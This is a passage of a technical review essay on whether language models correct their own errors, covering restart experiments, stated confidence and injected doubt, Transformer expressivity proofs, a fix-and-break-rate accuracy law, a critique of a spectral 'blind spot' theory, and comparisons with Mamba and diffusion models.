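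When a model corrects itself depends largely on the text already in its response. McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of off-topic responses and had the same model continue them without interference. The model started again in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under interference on the same prompts. About 95 percent of the restarts without interference improved the answer, compared with about half of those under interference. The model's own irrelevant text was enough to trigger a restart, so restarting doesn't require any ability to sense the interference directly.

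Why models stay on topic after correcting themselves is harder to explain. Under continued interference, text following a natural correction scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with no passage. Relevant text in the context accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the network.

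Getting models to restart their answers more often didn't make each restart more likely to help. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but about half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on artificial corrections also produced more restarts without raising their success rate.

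### Confidence at the wrong step

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models express doubt at the moment they go wrong. Four instruction-tuned models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. After each step, the models stated as percentages how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step. In a check on 100 solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85. Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 2,017 solutions with an error.

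Stated confidence in the solution barely moved at the first wrong step, where it averaged between 95.1 and 99.9 percent, depending on the model. It dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6 percent of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from the first wrong step or later ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Yuan's study also tested two of these models, and its probes reached 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B on whole solutions. The tests differ, and Theron didn't measure internal activity, but the results suggest that these models' stated confidence doesn't reflect some of the information inside them.

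The doubt comes from the second part of the study. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue eight times. In another condition, Theron kept the original confidence figures and added "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error", with the number of the first wrong step. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows the models' average success rate on their original attempts at these problems.

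| Model | 95% confidence | 10% confidence | 10%, with instructions to recheck | "Wait", with the step named | Original attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 35.2 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 42 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 60 |

All four models did better after an expression of doubt. Phi-4's solve rate reached 43 percent, although Theron writes that solve rates stayed below 40 percent in every condition. Doubt did harm when the step was correct: lowering the stated confidence from 95 to 10 percent reduced Llama's success rate from 81.8 to 68.8 percent and Phi-4's from 93.8 to 75.7 percent.

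This trade-off determines how accurate an outside monitor would have to be. Let G be the gain from inserting doubt after a wrong step, L the loss after a right one, and q the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. Inserting doubt helps if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, so

q > L/(G + L)

For Llama, G is 10.2 points and L is 13.0, so at least 56 percent of the flags would have to be right. The threshold is 36 percent for Qwen and 67 percent for Mistral. The models' stated confidence is a poor basis for such flags because it hardly distinguishes right steps from wrong ones.

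### Where self-correction breaks down

Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck, because the models respond to doubt but don't raise it themselves. The solve rates suggest that repair is at least as weak. Even when told which step was wrong, every model had a lower solve rate than on its original attempts, so starting over would probably have worked better. This comparison is rough, because more of the wrong steps may have come from problems the model usually fails. But Yuan's models also repaired very few errors after perfect detection, as did Sun's after mostly accurate flags.

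Better error detection could have helped Gemma fix about twice as many of its wrong trivia answers. The model changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. If it had changed all 1,764 with the same success rate, about two thirds would still have been wrong. The success rate was about the same whether or not Gemma had just judged its first answer wrong.

Models can repair mistakes well when they are told what is wrong. Coding agents fixed 91 percent of defects once Patel and colleagues had described them. The internal signals found so far are much less specific, indicating at best that an answer is probably wrong. Models often fail to act even on these signals, as Gemma did when it approved most of its errors. But the larger obstacle in these experiments is working out from such a signal what needs to be fixed.

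## What has been proved about Transformers, and whether other architectures differ

A mathematical proof can cover every model of a given design, which no experiment can. However, most proofs about what Transformers can do show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. For example, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) point out in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that suitable weights exist for adding numbers of any length, given unlimited precision and intermediate text. Yet the trained models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made mistakes on long sums.

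### Learning from scored attempts

In their proof, Wang and colleagues treat self-correction as a kind of learning that happens while the model runs. The model's input contains a question, several earlier answers and a score for each. The model has to produce a better answer than the earlier ones without any change to its weights.

To make this tractable, the proof represents the question and each answer as lists of numbers instead of text. An answer is good if it is close to the correct one. The model isn't given the correct answer, so it has to use the scores to determine which way to adjust its own.

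Suppose the current prediction is z, and there are two earlier answers, y₁ with the higher score and y₂ with the lower. A standard formula from preference training turns distances into the probability that y₁ ranks above y₂:

P = exp(−‖z − y₁‖²) / (exp(−‖z − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖z − y₂‖²))

The ranking loss is −log P, which is small when z is much closer to the better answer. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, reduces a loss by small steps. One step of size η moves the prediction by

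2η(y₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂) = 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂)

where β₁ and β₂ add up to 1 and are larger for the answer nearer to z. The prediction therefore moves in the direction that leads from the worse answer to the better one. Suppose the correct answer is 6, the current prediction is 3, and the earlier answers are 5 (better) and 1 (worse). Both are equally far from 3, so β₂ is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the prediction moves by 0.4 to 3.4. If the scores were the wrong way round, it would move to 2.6, away from the correct answer.

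Wang and colleagues then choose weights that make a single attention layer carry out this step. One attention head copies the highest-scoring answer, y₁. A second head averages the answers with the weights β₁ and β₂, and the difference between the two results gives the step. The layer actually shifts the stored answers rather than the prediction, which has the same effect on the loss. The construction needs softmax attention, the standard kind, because softmax can put nearly all of its weight on the highest score.

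With more than two answers, the loss has a term for each place in the ranking. Softmax can easily pick out the top answer but not the second or third, so the construction uses one Transformer block per place. In each block, a three-head attention layer handles the best remaining answer, and the feed-forward layer (the MLP) then hides that answer so that the next block can find the next best. One step with 20 answers takes 19 blocks.

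The proof assumes the scores are given. They could come from a person, a program or the model itself, and the proof does not show that a model can produce accurate ones. It therefore supports calling self-correction universal only in the sense that suitable weights exist.

### Does training find such weights?

Wang and colleagues also trained small Transformers on this number task, and ordinary training found weights that worked. Their main model had 20 layers with three heads each, and its error fell as it saw more scored answers. Gradient descent did better with few answers, but the Transformer did slightly better with about 14.

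Changing or removing parts of the model gave results that match the construction. Models with five layers did much worse, and adding layers beyond 15 helped little. Models with one attention head did poorly, while those with three, four or six did about equally well. Without the feed-forward part, the model couldn't do the task. Replacing some of the scores with random numbers raised the error sharply.

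The results don't show that the trained networks used the method in the proof. In these tests, an answer with score r was a mixture of the correct answer, with weight r, and noise, with weight 1 − r. Copying the highest-scoring of 20 answers would therefore leave an average squared error of only about 1 percent of the correct answer's squared size, and the networks may have learned something closer to copying. They were also trained only on scored answers, so their success shows that a Transformer can learn this kind of correction through training, not that it has the ability without it.

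The researchers then tested real chatbots on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B answered, checked their answers for bias, and answered again. Their answers improved in most categories, and Vicuna gained more in the categories where its checks were more accurate. When the researchers controlled the quality of the assessments, better assessments led to better final answers. A model with 1.8 billion parameters couldn't correct itself even with correct assessments. This is consistent with the proof, which requires depth, but small models have many other weaknesses that could explain the failure. As in the other tests on bias, the review prompt also specified what kind of change to make.

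### Choosing among built-in experts

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves a broader theorem. It shows how to combine K Transformers, each an expert at a different task, into one Transformer that finds the right expert by trial and error. The combined network is about K times as wide as one expert and only slightly deeper.

The network works in rounds. It first generates a token that names an expert, then generates an answer as that expert would. An outside verifier scores the answer, and the score goes into the text. Another part of the network uses all the scores so far to select the next expert. While one expert is active, the attention heads of the others attend only to a token that contributes nothing, so they don't interfere.

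The theorem limits how far the final answer falls short of the best possible score:

shortfall after T rounds ≤ λ + reg(T)

Here λ is the shortfall of the best expert in the pool, and reg(T) is the additional shortfall from not yet having identified that expert. With a good selection method, reg(T) shrinks over more rounds. If no expert can solve the problem, λ is large and more rounds won't help.

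*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* therefore assumes reliable outside feedback after every attempt, so the correction it studies is extrinsic. It also assumes a slightly unusual position encoding and a Transformer made only of attention layers. The authors build the weights by hand from those of the experts. Like the 2024 proof, the theorem supports the claim that suitable weights exist, and it does so for many tasks at once. It gives no reason to expect a trained model to correct itself unaided.

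The accompanying experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Small Transformers received a logic puzzle and a string of five letters, each "a" or "b", and had to copy the string if the puzzle had a solution and reverse it if not. Without feedback, accuracy was about 63 percent at every model size. With a verifier, the larger models were almost perfectly accurate.

A model that ignored the puzzle and always copied the string would do about as well as the models without feedback. Copying was right for the half of the test puzzles that had a solution. It was also right for a quarter of the rest, because a random string of five such letters reads the same backwards a quarter of the time, which brings the total to 62.5 percent. In the training data, 90 percent of the puzzles had a solution, so always copying was easy to learn. With a verifier, a model could copy first and reverse the string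 if the verifier rejected the copy, without ever solving a puzzle. The experiment shows that Transformers can learn to switch after negative feedback, but when there are only two options, rejecting one identifies the correct answer.

### The law of repeated rounds

Neither theorem predicts how accurate a real model will be after several rounds of review. A simpler calculation does, if the fix rate f and the break rate b stay the same in every round. If Aₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, the identity for a single revision becomes

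Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − b) + (1 − Aₜ)f

As with repeated edits to code, accuracy stops changing at L = f/(f + b). Subtracting L from both sides gives

Aₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − f − b)(Aₜ − L)

so each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − f − b. After t rounds,

Aₜ = L − (1 − f − b)ᵗ(L − A₀)

With f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the limit is 0.857 and the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.65 per round. In percent:

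| Rounds of review | Starting at 50 | Starting at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 86.2 |
| No end | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The limit is also the break-even point for a single round, since review helps only a model that starts below it.

The factor 1 − f − b is the chance of a right answer after a right one, minus the chance of a right answer after a wrong one. If it is zero, the new answer doesn't depend on whether the old one was right, as if the model had started again. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, the factor was only 0.11.

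Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published and tested this law in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured both rates in one round and predicted the curve for five rounds. In each round they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets because of the cost. On graphs, the predicted and measured curves were close.

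They also set Llama-3-8B's starting accuracy to different values from 0 to 100 percent by choosing its first answers. The final accuracy was the same each time, as the law predicts. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell towards a lower limit.

The law's limit on accuracy depends on the model, prompt and task, and training can change it. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rates on competition mathematics implied a limit of 24 percent before training with Google DeepMind's SCoRe method and 86 percent afterwards, though real accuracy might never reach either figure. Yang and colleagues write that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they found were not very high, but this goes too far given that training can change those limits.

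### When the rates change

The law's weak point is its assumption that the rates are constant. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers have a 60 percent chance of being fixed in each round, the other half have no chance, and the model never breaks a right answer. The fix rate in the first round is 30 percent, so the law predicts that three rounds will fix 66 percent of the errors. They would actually fix only 47 percent, because the errors the model can't fix make up a growing share of those that remain. Li saw something like this with DeepSeek-Chat, which fixed few further errors after the first round.

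The test with different starting accuracies doesn't rule this out, because if every question had its own rates, each would have its own limit, and the average of those limits wouldn't depend on the starting point either. Yang and colleagues checked directly whether the average rates stayed constant over several rounds and found that they nearly did, but they report this check only for Llama-3-8B.

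The law also can't describe accuracy that rises and then falls, because under it accuracy moves steadily towards the limit as long as f + b is below 1. In the bias tests by Wang and colleagues, Vicuna-7B began to get worse after about one round of assessing itself, but it improved for up to three rounds when the assessments were correct. Their method keeps earlier answers and assessments in the context, so one bad assessment can affect several later rounds.

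*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) tested whether rates measured on one set of problems predict results on another. Mistral solved arithmetic problems and pairs of equations, then tried again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the result. This is correction with outside help, but the same calculation applies. On a new sample, predictions of final accuracy based on rates averaged over all the problems were 12 points too high for the equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each kind of problem reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points.

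The rates also depend on what is in the prompt. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 working programs by itself, it broke 28 of them. When it also saw material that Mistral had written to help, it broke 100. Reitich concludes that the rates describe a particular operation on a particular set of tasks, and aren't fixed properties of a model. (Reitich also reports that Liu and Meng derived the same break-even condition independently in 2026.)

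The law therefore doesn't support any of the senses of "universal". It would apply equally well to a person or to a program that changed answers at random. It predicts where accuracy will end up from measured values of f and b, but it doesn't explain why any model would have a high fix rate.

### The spectral theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, from July 2026, proposes a mathematical explanation for why models correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own text. It also gives a condition that is supposed to hold for text, image and video models.

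The theory starts with the model's internal state hₜ at step t, and assumes that each state equals the previous one plus some change. A small disturbance to one state then affects the next, and a matrix Jₜ describes how. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives

F = J₁J₂ … J_T

which turns a disturbance at the start into its effect at the end. The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, it indicates whether applying F again and again makes disturbances grow (ρ above 1) or die out (ρ below 1). The main theorem is that the blind spot exists if and only if ρ is at least 1. The other assumptions are that the matrices are bounded, that F has a single largest eigenvalue and, for the results about reinforcement learning, that training takes limited steps.

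The first problem is that this describes a recurrent network better than a Transformer. In a Transformer, the residual stream builds up through the layers at a single position, and the next position starts again from its own token, so its state isn't the previous position's state plus a change.

The second problem is how the proof links growth to detection. When ρ is below 1, a disturbance fades, and the proof concludes that the model can detect and revise the error. But a fading disturbance could just as well go unnoticed. When ρ is 1 or more, the proof concludes that the model can't detect the disturbance, even though an earlier step has it exceeding the "detection threshold".

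There are also plain mathematical errors. The spectral radius describes what happens when the same matrix is applied many times, but a model generates a text once. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) has spectral radius 0, yet it multiplies some disturbances by ten the first time it is applied. One lemma, that the spectral radius of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their spectral radii, is false. The matrices with rows (0, 1), (0, 0) and rows (0, 0), (1, 0) both have spectral radius 0, but their product has spectral radius 1.

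A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". It assigns each word a strength κ between 0 and 1, and holds that the word triggers correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If ρ is at least 1, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with a positive strength exceeds it. This is the case in which the blind spot is supposed to exist, and the paper calls the threshold "vacuous" there. To explain the success of "Wait", the paper uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which its main theorem rules out a blind spot.

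The evidence doesn't rescue the theory. These are the reported figures for the four text models:

| Model | Estimated ρ | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is. The abstract reports that predictions match measured rates within 3.2 percent, but that figure is the typical error of a straight line fitted to the measured rates afterwards. A line fitted to just the four models above misses by about 3.1 points, which isn't impressive because the points form two clusters and a line can easily pass close to both. The two models with small blind spots are also the two reasoning models, so their training could explain the difference without ρ.

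The results table also gives these four models an average blind spot of 64.5 percent without any correction method, but their actual average is about 36 percent. Tsui measured the 64.5 percent figure on a different set of fourteen models.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* therefore doesn't establish its theorems for real Transformers. Even a sound version would support only a universal condition for failure, and wouldn't show how many trained models meet it.

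### A rougher theory with better tests

Raju and Netrapalli make no claim to a rigorous proof, but their theory of errors has passed a much harder test. They assume that small inaccuracies in attention add up as a task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

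accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200.

They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists, with three reasoning models and 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. A formula that assumes an independent chance of error at every token, as the argument for exponential decay does, fitted poorly. But their formula covers only final accuracy. If a model corrects mistakes in its chain of thought, that counts only as less noise, so the theory can't distinguish a model that corrects its errors from one that rarely makes them.

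### Recurrent and state-space models

Nobody seems to have trained full language models of different designs on the same text and then given them the same tests of self-correction.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) comes close in its design, comparing Transformers with Mamba, a type of state-space model. Like recurrent networks, Mamba models keep a running summary of the text, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. All the models had 8 billion parameters and the same training data. The Mamba models matched or beat the Transformer on many of 35 tasks, but they were worse at recalling information from the text and at learning from examples in the prompt, and were nearly 15 points behind on one test.

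Poor recall might make written self-correction harder, since a model has to look back at what it wrote. But a model that recalls its mistakes less exactly might also be less influenced by them. The study didn't test self-correction, so it doesn't show whether poor recall helps or hurts.

Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test with their number task. They replaced softmax attention with linear attention, a simpler form that can run as a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, and the model could then hardly do the task. This suggests that softmax attention has an advantage when a model must pick the best of several scored attempts. But this is one artificial task with the scores supplied, and other recurrent designs might manage it. The LSTM that He and colleagues tested also recovered after damaged openings, but only in fluency.

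### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models seem better suited to self-correction because they pass over a text repeatedly and could change earlier tokens. But many diffusion models, such as LLaDA, are also Transformers, so comparing them with ordinary language models doesn't isolate the effect of the Transformer design.

Many diffusion models don't revise anything, because their decoding rule, which decides what tokens to reveal on each pass, never hides a token again. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, left LLaDA-8B's weights unchanged but added a small controller that can hide a token so that the model fills it in again. On two sets of mathematics problems, the main version reached 58.5 percent accuracy with 32 passes, compared with 46.3 percent for the best earlier method in their comparison. With 256 passes, it reached 66.3 percent. Another group's controller, which could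 only reveal tokens, scored 12.4 percent with 32 passes but 64.6 percent with 256. The two controllers differ in other ways, but the ability to revise seems mainly to have reduced the computation needed.

Models also had to be trained to revise. Zhang and colleagues first trained their controller on reference answers and then rewarded it for correct results. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) explains that the usual training isn't enough because the model has to see tokens that are wrong, not just hidden, to learn how to handle them. It argues for training on the model's own errors, because random errors waste effort on mistakes the model wouldn't make. *RIV* (2025) similarly warns that when errors are artificial, trivial ones can crowd out the valuable logical ones. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with ordinary models.

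*Reviser* has the cleanest comparison of this kind, but it isolates the effect of training, not architecture. After training on self-correction, models with a delete action removed tokens to which another language model also assigned low probability, with a median of 0.002, compared with 0.085 for the tokens they kept. A model with 100 million parameters that learned to write in the same order, but without the self-correction training, scored zero on every test with planted mistakes. It may never have learned to use the delete action for that purpose, but its failure shows that a Transformer that can delete text doesn't necessarily correct itself.

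None of these results shows whether Transformers learn self-correction more easily than other designs. A good test would take a pair of models like those in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* and compare how often each model fixes its own natural errors with how often it succeeds by starting again.
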